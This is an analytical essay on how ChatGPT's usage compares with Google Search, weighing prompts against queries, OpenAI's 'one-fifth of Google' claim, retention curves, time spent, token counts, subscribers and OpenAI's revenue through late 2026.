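Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, OpenAI Announces* points out that Google published the number of searches, not users, in its early years, so Google Search can't be placed beside ChatGPT and Facebook on a chart of users by product age. Comparisons between Google and ChatGPT therefore tend to set the number of prompts (messages sent to a chatbot) against the number of queries (searches submitted to a search engine).

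### Google's history in searches

Google launched in September 1998 and has disclosed its search volume only now and then since.

| Year | Years since launch | Searches a day | Searches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 6 | 200 million | 73 billion |
| 2009 | 11 | 1 billion or 4 billion | 365 billion or 1.5 trillion |
| 2025 | 26 | 13.7 billion | 5 trillion |

Search Engine Journal gives 4 billion Google searches a day for 2009, while BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives 365 billion a year, or 1 billion a day. The lower figure seems more likely because it implies a gentler slowdown in growth, from about 38% a year over the five years before 2009 to about 18% a year over the next sixteen. The higher figure would imply a drop from about 80% a year to about 8% over the same periods.

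The daily figure for 2025 is 5 trillion divided by 365. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Users Send 2.5 Billion Prompts a Day* quotes a marketing firm's estimate of 13.7 billion as independent support, but the two figures match so exactly that the firm may have done the same division.

Calculating how many people searched from any of these totals requires knowing how often each person searched. The 200 million daily searches in 2004 could have come from 200 million people searching once or 20 million people searching ten times.

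### 365 billion "searches" in two years

According to a chart in a May 2025 report from BOND, Mary Meeker's investment firm, ChatGPT reached 365 billion "annual searches" in two years, 5.5 times faster than Google, which took eleven.

The 365 billion figure is an estimate based on about 1 billion "daily queries", which OpenAI had disclosed in December 2024, according to the chart's note. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* reports that Altman said that month that ChatGPT received about a billion prompts a day. BOND's chart therefore counts prompts as searches, including requests to rewrite a cover letter and follow-ups such as "make it shorter".

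Multiplying a daily figure from December by 365 also assumes that December was typical of the whole year. ChatGPT's weekly users tripled in the 13 months to December 2024. If messages grew at the same pace, people sent roughly 230 billion in 2024, and ChatGPT didn't reach 365 billion prompts in a 12-month period until some months into 2025. This correction alone would reduce the 5.5 figure to between 4 and 5. If Search Engine Journal is right about 2009, Google passed a billion searches a day around 2007, which would reduce the figure further.

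### What each unit includes

A chatbot conversation usually takes several prompts. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 310 ChatGPT users for *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* and found an average of 4.8 prompts per conversation. But people also repeat and refine their Google searches. Someone who searches for flights to Lisbon and then adds a month has submitted two queries. Comparing the number of ChatGPT conversations with the number of Google queries would therefore understate ChatGPT's use relative to Google's.

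Many prompts ask for something that a search engine can't do, such as drafting a letter or writing code. Semrush, a marketing software company, compared ChatGPT prompts with its database of more than 27 billion search keywords. MediaPost's *Search Fills The Gaps For AI Chat* reports that between 65% and 85% of prompts matched no keyword for most of the period Semrush studied. That probably exaggerates the difference in what people want. A manager whose team keeps missing deadlines might search Google for project management software but describe the problem to ChatGPT, and only the search would match a keyword.

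Google's total is inflated too. People often type the name of a site they already know because it's quicker than typing the address, and Google counts each of these as a search. If these made up a third of Google's searches, excluding them would raise the ratio of ChatGPT prompts to Google searches by 50%.

Some searches come from software, such as tools that check where a website ranks, and software can send prompts too. Google gave no figure for automated use with its 5 trillion searches, and OpenAI gave none with its count of prompts. ChatGPT also searches automatically, and can send several queries to a search engine to answer one question. Amani and colleagues found that when a chatbot searched the web, the median number of queries per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that OpenAI probably relies heavily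 on its own index and Microsoft's Bing, though some people suspect that it sends some queries to Google. Any queries that reach Google could be counted in both companies' totals.

### The correction for July 2025

In July 2025 ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion prompts a day, or 18% of Google's 13.7 billion searches. Stox, in *ChatGPT Has 12% of Google’s Search Volume*, worked out how far that ratio falls when only some prompts count as searches:

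| Prompts counted as searches | Share of prompts | Prompts a day | Ratio to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 100% | 2.5 billion | 18% |
| Things people traditionally searched for on Google | 65% | 1.6 billion | 12% |
| Asking for information or advice | 51.6% | 1.3 billion | 9% |
| Seeking information | 24% | 600 million | 4% |

Stox, who worked for the search marketing company Ahrefs when he wrote this, prefers 12%. He argues that the narrower categories leave out translations, calculations and coding problems, which people have long used Google for. That's a reasonable objection to the 4%, but the 65% is his own judgment from looking at examples. Others often quote the 12% without explaining this.

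The 24% and 51.6% figures come from *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, which OpenAI published in September 2025. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella later gave their own study the same title. The OpenAI study's main sample is a random selection of messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025 on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. According to Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, the sample excludes business and education plans, people under 18, logged-out users and anyone who had opted out of having their chats used for training.

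David Deming, a Harvard economist who co-wrote the study, explains the classification on his blog, forklightning. The AI model GPT-5 assigned each sampled message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context. The researchers grouped these topics into broader categories and checked the model's choices against human judgments of other chats. The "Seeking Information" category covers facts about people, places and things, along with products to buy and recipes. Deming calls it the closest substitute for web search.

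The comparison depends heavily on what the category includes. How-to advice and health questions fall under "Practical Guidance", which made up 28.3% of messages, and translation falls under "Writing". Many people would have taken all of these to Google. Deming separates guidance from information because ChatGPT can adapt a workout plan as the person replies, while a search engine gives the same static results. But that distinction is about how the answer is delivered, and a person with a sore knee may still have used ChatGPT instead of Google.

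Seeking Information grew from 14% to 24% in a year, so 24% is a better figure for July 2025 than the 21.3% average over the whole sample.

### Messages or conversations?

Reports of the study use both "conversations" and "messages". Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* has "1 In 4 Conversations" in its headline, and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives some shares of conversations and others of messages. The model classified single messages, so the 24% appears to be a share of messages, which is the kind of share the July correction requires.

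The sampling makes this less certain. Solveo reports that the researchers took one message from each of 1.1 million conversations. If so, a conversation of twenty messages counted no more than one with a single message, and unless the researchers adjusted for length, the 24% is really closer to a share of conversations. (Accounts of the sample differ. OpenAI's summary mentions 1.5 million conversations, and *What ChatGPT Users Want* has 1.58 million messages from 1.1 million conversations.)

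The distinction would change the result if people who want a fact ask once and leave. In *The real search engine market share of ChatGPT*, Landwehr (2025) says that most search-like exchanges take fewer than two messages. He was answering critics who divide ChatGPT's total by eight, a common estimate of messages per conversation, to conclude that it has only 0.5% of Google's volume. His objection is sound because the average of eight includes long writing and debugging sessions. But if searches are short, they would also make up a smaller share of messages than of conversations. If searches take two messages and the average conversation takes 4.8, the 24% of conversations that are searches would contain only 10% of messages, and the ratio to Google would be about 1.8% instead of 4.4%.

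Landwehr, whose company sells tools for tracking how brands appear in AI answers, tries to confirm the 4% figure using website traffic. Sites received 24 clicks from ChatGPT for every 4,135 from Google. If 40% of Google searches and 5% of ChatGPT searches lead to a click, ChatGPT has 4.6% of Google's search volume. This only weakly supports the 4% figure, because nobody outside OpenAI knows ChatGPT's click rate. A rate of 10% would put ChatGPT at 2.3% of Google's volume, and a rate of 2% would put it at 12%.

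In *ShareChat* (2025), a set of publicly shared conversations, 34.2% of messages to ChatGPT sought information, which would raise the July ratio to about 6%. This sample is probably less typical than OpenAI's, because people may be more likely to share a useful answer than a rewritten email. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that information seeking declined modestly over three years among their participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, while OpenAI's study found a steep rise worldwide over one year. Their sample is far smaller, but it gives some reason to doubt that the share keeps rising everywhere.

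OpenAI also published a narrower count around April 2025, when ChatGPT ran more than a billion web searches in a week, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT search hits a billion weekly queries*. That is about 1% of Google's volume. Part of the gap between 1% and 4% is probably due to questions that ChatGPT answered without searching the web.

Applying the study to BOND's chart shrinks ChatGPT's lead but doesn't remove it. If about 19% of prompts sought information in December 2024, halfway between 14% and 24%, ChatGPT was handling about 190 million information-seeking prompts a day 25 months after launch. Google handled about 200 million searches a day in 2004, roughly six years after its launch. ChatGPT therefore reached a similar volume about three times as fast as Google, rather than the 5.5 times in BOND's chart, though far more people were online by then.

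### OpenAI's one-fifth

On November 2, 2026, Fry said at an OpenAI dinner for journalists in New York that ChatGPT's volume of "search-like queries" was about one-fifth of Google's query volume. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, found the figure surprising, partly because Google says its query volume has never been higher.

Fry didn't say which Google figure he used, what period the comparison covered or whether it was worldwide, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s*. He also described a search in two ways, as any question that makes ChatGPT search the web and as "basically anything" that people would once have taken to a traditional search engine. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) adds that each question of the first kind counts separately, even within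 one conversation.

The total depends on which prompts are counted. According to 凤凰网, Fry's count excludes requests to define a term and simple instructions, which people used to look up on Google. IT之家 reports that it also excludes requests purely for writing or coding.

A rough calculation gives the share of ChatGPT messages that must be search-like for the total to equal one-fifth of Google's searches. One-fifth of Google's 13.7 billion daily searches is about 2.7 billion. In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If its 1.2 billion weekly users now send messages at the same rate, they send 4.4 billion a day, and 62% of those would have to be search-like. That is close to Stox's 65% and far above the 24% that sought information in OpenAI's study. If each user now sends twice as many messages, the required share falls to 31%. Google's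 volume has grown since early 2025, so both percentages are probably somewhat too low.

Fry's 20% is therefore best compared with Stox's 12% for July 2025. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about 70% between July 2025 and November 2026, which would take 12% to about 20% if nothing else changed. That makes Fry's statement plausible, but the increase mostly reflects growth in the number of users. Comparing the 20% with the 4% would wrongly suggest that ChatGPT had gained nearly fivefold on Google in sixteen months.

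The narrower definition, which counts only questions that lead to a web search, would require ChatGPT to search far more often than Amani and colleagues observed. They gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models and counted how many led each one to search the web:

| Model | Prompts that led to a web search |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 417 |
| o4-mini | 634 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 |

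The top three are all OpenAI models, and one of them searched more than four times as often as another. Written instructions also affected how often a model searched. When the researchers gave o4-mini the instructions meant for GPT-5.3-chat, it ran searches for 478 prompts instead of 634.

OpenAI could therefore multiply its count of searches by changing the model or its instructions, even if people asked the same questions. Amani and colleagues found that the share of prompts leading to a web search has been rising on all four chatbots they studied, so ChatGPT may now search the web for a much larger share of prompts than GPT-5.3-chat did. If so, part of its progress toward Google's volume reflects a change in the software rather than in what people use it for.

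Whether ChatGPT had overtaken Bing by July 2025 also depends on what counts as a search. Stox concludes that it had, citing an estimate of 1.2 billion Bing searches a day. That holds if requests for advice count, but the 600 million prompts that sought information were only half of Bing's total. By November 2026, ChatGPT was very probably ahead on any broad definition.

### Google's queries are growing too

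Five days before Fry spoke, Pichai told investors that Google's queries were growing faster, year on year, than at any time in the past five years. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that Pichai credited Google's AI features. Pichai gave no growth rate, so the size of the acceleration is unknown.

Both companies' statements can be true if Google is growing and ChatGPT is growing faster. Graphite estimates that combined use of search engines and AI search rose by 26% worldwide in 2025, and that use of Google did not decline. The study of households that gained access to ChatGPT's web search also found no detectable fall in their ordinary searches.

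What Google counts as a query may also be changing. Google is merging AI Overviews, AI Mode and ordinary search into one experience. If Google counts each follow-up question in AI Mode as a query, its total will start to include the kind of back-and-forth that inflates ChatGPT's total. Google also handles more than 50 billion visual searches a month, which are searches that use a picture. That is at least 600 billion a year, or 12% of the 5 trillion, and it is unclear whether the growth Pichai described includes them.

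ChatGPT could be taking searches from Google even though Google is growing. People might have searched Google even more without ChatGPT, and a good deal of switching can go unnoticed in a total that both companies' AI features are pushing up.

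## Frequency, time, tokens and revenue

Total use of a chatbot can grow because more people use it or because each person uses it more. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* uses browsing records to separate the two. ChatGPT sessions per household in its sample tripled between October 2024 and July 2025. Its breakdown implies that the share of households using ChatGPT grew about 2.3-fold, while sessions in each household that used it grew about 30%. Most of the growth therefore came from more households using ChatGPT, which user counts already measure. Other kinds of evidence better show how much each person uses a chatbot, and incidental use inflates some of them less.

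### How often people use AI

Nearly 90% of American generative AI users say they use it every week, but only about a quarter say every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. If those shares apply to the 62% of adults under 65 who used generative AI in May 2026, about 55% of that age group used it weekly and 15% daily.

Facebook's users probably visited more regularly when the site was a similar age. According to its 2012 prospectus, Facebook had 185 million daily users and 360 million monthly users in December 2009, a little over three years after it opened to the public, so 51% of its monthly users visited on an average day. By September 2012, when it reached a billion monthly users, the ratio was 58%.

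The survey's figure of one quarter isn't directly comparable with Facebook's 51%, because someone who uses AI five days a week isn't a daily user in the survey, but a company would count that person as active on five days out of seven. If everyone who uses AI weekly but not daily used it one day a week, about 35% of all users would be active on an average day. If they used it three days a week, the figure would be 53%, slightly above Facebook's in 2009.

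A rough estimate for ChatGPT alone puts it further behind. Epoch AI uses a figure of 160 million daily users for March 2025. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users that February and 500 million in April, so between 32% and 40% of its weekly users were active on an average day. The share of its monthly users must have been lower. People could value ChatGPT as much as Facebook and still open it less often, because friends post something new every day, while a person with no question has little reason to open a chatbot.

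Accidental use inflates a monthly user count far more than a daily one, so a low ratio of daily to monthly users can be a sign of it. But the ratio doesn't work for AI Overviews, because frequent searchers would look like habitual users even if they ignored every summary.

### Who comes back

A cohort curve follows the people who joined in one month and records how many use the product in each later month. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), a study of an AI tool for searching medical records, defines the retention rate for a given month as the number of people in the cohort who used the tool at least once that month, divided by the size of the cohort. Someone who skips March and returns in April counts in April, so the curve can rise. The study leaves out August 2026 because its data end on August 6, and including only six days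 would have made it look as if many users had left.

Most people who try a product by accident or out of curiosity stop using it after the first month. The level at which the retention curve flattens shows how many users formed a habit.

Retention across a whole user base is much less informative. Suppose a product starts with 200 devoted users and 800 casual ones, and no new users join. Each month, 95% of the remaining devoted users stay, but only half of the remaining casual users do.

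| Month | Users | Share who stay for the next month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 59% |
| 1 | 590 | 64% |
| 2 | 381 | 71% |
| 3 | 271 | 78% |
| 4 | 213 | |

A product's retention can rise every month while it loses nearly four fifths of its users, because the casual users leave, even if nobody becomes more loyal. For this reason, Evans was puzzled by a chart in BOND's 2025 report that compared the retention of ChatGPT and Google. Rapid growth can lower retention by continually adding newcomers who are likely to leave, so a popular new product can look worse than an old one.

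OpenAI has published something close to cohort data and found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. It used a 0.1% sample of accounts created between October 15, 2025 and May 1, 2026. The records end on May 31, so only people who joined in roughly the first six weeks could have reached six months. The sample also excludes anyone who sent no messages in their first 28 days.

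OpenAI doesn't specify whether its average counts people who later quit as zeros. Suppose 40 people send three messages a day and 60 send one, for an average of 1.8. If the 60 quit and the other 40 don't change their usage, the average among those who remain rises 67%, to 3, although nobody is using ChatGPT more. If the quitters are counted as zeros, the average falls to 1.2. A 50% rise is therefore impressive if OpenAI counted the quitters, but otherwise it may partly reflect who stayed.

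A Slashdot summary of OpenAI's 2025 study reports that long-term users' daily activity had been flat since June 2025 and that almost all recent growth came from new sign-ups. But the study came out that September, so the plateau had lasted three months at most, and those months included school holidays in much of the world.

People who start using a second chatbot don't seem to abandon the first. American ChatGPT users who installed Claude in early 2026 used ChatGPT about 5% less a month later, according to Sensor Tower data reported in ICTbusiness' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time*. That fits the finding that a product can lose market share while keeping its users.

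### Minutes and hours

Evans suspects that all AI metrics will eventually reduce to money and time. Time spent has an advantage over a user count because someone who opens a chatbot by mistake adds only a few seconds to the total.

The most recent estimates, from Epoch AI, are that in November 2025 ChatGPT users spent about 17 minutes a day in its app and Gemini users about 11. ChatGPT's figure had risen by only 6% since March, while Gemini's had more than doubled from about 5 minutes. These estimates are over a year old and exclude time spent on the websites. Evans also warns that outside firms find it hard to measure time on phones.

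More time spent in a product isn't always better. Google tried to get people off its search page quickly, since a fast exit usually meant they had found what they wanted. A better chatbot might take one minute to answer a question that used to take five. Agents make time even harder to interpret, because a person can assign a task in thirty seconds and leave the software to work on it for an hour.

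The best-known objection to claims of record adoption nevertheless depends on hours of use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that comparing numbers of users is misleading if the users of one technology spend far longer with it. They accepted the survey result that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but noted that most used it infrequently, so it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They also noted that buying a computer was expensive compared with using generative AI. They concluded that, depending on the measure, generative AI may well have spread much more slowly than the computer did.

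Workers probably spent more total hours using computers than using AI at the same stage of adoption. About 38 months after launch, the share of American workers using AI was 1.7 times the share who had used computers. Computers would still have had more total hours of use if each user spent more than 1.7 times as long on them, and many of those users were clerks and secretaries who presumably sat at a screen for much of the day.

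Bick and colleagues partly agree, and describe current use at work as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five detailed occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but the share exceeds 70% in only one out of six. No specific task they asked about had an adoption rate above 70%. They also found that people who use AI for one kind of work tend to start using it for others, as if they only had to learn it once. If so, use will deepen with experience, and shallow use may be just an early stage. This evidence is mostly about who uses AI for which tasks, though, and doesn't measure hours of use.

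Epoch AI responds by pointing to revenue, which reflects both the number of users and how much they use the products. By that measure, AI companies have grown faster than Google or Uber did, and Epoch AI thinks it would be very hard to argue that adoption has been slow. This is a good response to the view that people are only dabbling. It doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because a few companies spending heavily on AI could produce the same revenue as many workers using it all day.

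The dispute is partly about whether hours are the right unit. Someone in 1984 might have spent an hour at a terminal typing a report that a chatbot can now draft in a minute, so counting hours makes the slower tool look more widely used. Measuring how much work AI does would better show how much it is changing the economy, but neither the number of users nor the hours they spend captures that well.

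### Tokens

Some companies report use in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think* (2025) includes a Google chart showing, by an approximate reading, that Google's products together processed 9.7 trillion tokens in April 2024 and more than 480 trillion in April 2025. That is about a fifty-fold increase in a year, far larger than any change in Google's users.

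The number of tokens a request uses depends heavily on how the software answers. Interconnects estimates that an ordinary ChatGPT exchange in 2023 used between 100 and 1,000 tokens. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can use tens of thousands. Deep Research, an agent that reads many web pages and writes a report, uses about a million for one request. A person who requests one such report instead of asking a 1,000-token question therefore uses about a thousand times as many tokens, though each counts as one request.

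Agents can produce far more tokens than all other uses combined. TechRepublic reports that agentic work through Codex accounted for 99.8% of OpenAI's weekly output tokens "across the company", which probably refers to OpenAI's own employees, not its customers. If even a small share of consumers used agents this heavily, token totals would hide how much everyone else was using AI.

Token counts are also the measure most affected by incidental use. When Google's model writes a summary for someone who wanted a shop's address, the summary adds tokens whether or not anyone reads it. Interconnects suspects that Google reuses one summary for thousands of people. If so, token counts would understate how many people saw the feature, and still wouldn't show how many wanted it.

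Evans compares charts of tokens to charts of internet bandwidth in 1996, when something was clearly growing but nobody could tell what. If YouTube had published its bandwidth twenty years ago, an increase could have meant more viewers, more videos per viewer, longer videos or sharper pictures. Token totals can also fall because models become more efficient. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, so total tokens could fall even as people use the models more.

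Token volume can grow much faster than people's use of a product. Altman said in October 2024 that token volume across OpenAI's systems had grown fifty-fold in about a year, while the number of ChatGPT users had grown about three-fold. Epoch AI infers that tokens per user may have increased by as much as twenty-fold. Over the following nine months, sessions per household using ChatGPT grew by only 30% in the browsing records. The periods differ, and Altman's total included companies that build on OpenAI's models, but it seems unlikely that the typical person used ChatGPT twenty times as much.

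Google's latest figures cover only its API, the service through which other companies connect their own software to its models. Rijo gives these alongside the user counts for the Gemini app:

| Quarter | Tokens a minute through Google's API |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 7 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | More than 10 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | 16 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 22 billion |
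| Third quarter of 2026 | Nearly 32 billion |

The API alone processes 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 1.4 quadrillion a month, nearly three times what all of Google's products processed in April 2025. In one year, API token volume more than quadrupled while the Gemini app's monthly audience grew by 54%. This API growth is strong evidence of growing demand from businesses and software developers, but it provides very little evidence about consumers.

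### Who pays for ChatGPT

Paying for a chatbot is the clearest sign that someone chose it, because people don't subscribe just by coming across it. The sign weakens over time because subscriptions renew automatically and some people forget to cancel.

The table's figures up to April 2025 come from reports in The Information that Epoch AI collected, and the July 2025 subscriber figure is also from Epoch AI. The two most recent counts come from *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026).

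| Date | Paying | All users | Share paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 6 million | 110 million | 5.5% |
| December 2024 | 16 million | 350 million | 4.6% |
| April 2025 | 20 million | 500 million | 4.0% |
| July 2025 | 35 million | 700 million | 5.0% |
| February 2026 | More than 50 million | 900 million | 5.6% |
| December 2026 | More than 100 million, including business plans | 1.2 billion | 8.3% |

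The share of users who pay fell through early 2025 because the number of free users grew faster than the number of paying ones, as one would expect when a product spreads beyond enthusiasts. The number of paying users still more than tripled in the same period. The jump from 20 million subscribers in April to 35 million in July looks too fast, so the two figures may cover different plans.

The apparent rise to 8.3% comes at least partly from a change of definition, because December's 100 million subscribers include people whose employers pay, while February's 50 million were all consumers. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the split. At February's rate of 5.6%, about 67 million of the December subscribers would be consumers, so the consumer share has risen only if fewer than about 33 million are on business plans.

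Subscriber counts also depend on the price of a plan and on what free accounts include. OpenAI sells a cheap plan called Go, which makes it easier to become a subscriber. In October 2026, Google limited free Gemini accounts to its lightest model, Rijo reports. Either policy can add subscribers even if demand for the chatbot hasn't grown. Google doesn't publish the number of people who pay for its AI plans or the revenue from the Gemini app.

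### Revenue from users, businesses and advertisers

Consumer revenue is harder to determine than the number of subscribers. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's 35 million consumer subscribers in July 2025 would bring in at least $8.4 billion a year at $20 a month each. That was 70% of the company's annualized revenue of $12 billion. The same calculation for December 2026, using 100 million subscribers including those on business plans, gives $24 billion, or just under half of annualized revenue of about $50 billion. These estimates are rough because plans differ in price, but the consumer share has evidently shrunk.

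Advertising separates paying from choosing entirely, because advertisers pay for a product that users choose. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that ChatGPT advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year. That rate has since reached $3 billion, about 6% of the company's total, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026).

Revenue hardly helps to measure adoption when the AI is part of an older product. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported that Google's search revenue had grown 17% in a year, but that total doesn't separate what AI Overviews contributed from the ordinary growth of search advertising.

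OpenAI's revenue four years after ChatGPT's launch is far higher than Google's or Facebook's was four years after they were founded. Google took in about $440 million in 2002 and Facebook about $270 million in 2008, according to their later filings. ChatGPT turned four in November 2026, and OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of that year was about $10 billion, nearly twice Google's total revenue from its founding through 2004. Inflation explains only a small part of the difference.

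This comparison reflects how the companies make money at least as much as how quickly people adopted their products. Google and Facebook were free, and both built large audiences before they had much advertising to show them. Facebook's revenue was roughly $5 per monthly user in 2012, while OpenAI's current revenue is about $42 per weekly ChatGPT user, much of it from businesses. By revenue, OpenAI would rank ahead of early Facebook even with a tenth as many users.

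OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing, at least for a while. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Revenue had grown by nearly 50% between the second and third quarters. In August 2025 it was $13 billion and growing more than four-fold a year. At that pace, it would have reached about $80 billion by now.

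Annualized revenue is an informal measure. A company usually scales up its revenue from a month or a quarter, or sometimes a day, to a full year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it does this. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, says the company adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products. A figure that is partly a forecast can be wrong by several billion dollars, but such an error is less likely to explain a gap of 20%.

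The Journal's sources partly blame the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on November 17. Revenue had been flat since about the end of September, so the model's reception is a weak explanation for most of the pause. ChatGPT's announced audience also stayed at 1.2 billion weekly users over the same period. Revenue and weekly users measure different things, and both were flat, so a real slowdown in growth is more likely than a misleading figure.

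OpenAI's growth has slowed, but some of the money it expected may have gone to competitors, so the slowdown doesn't mean that people and businesses are losing interest in AI. Huxiu (虎嗅网) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's, and Anthropic is strongest with businesses.
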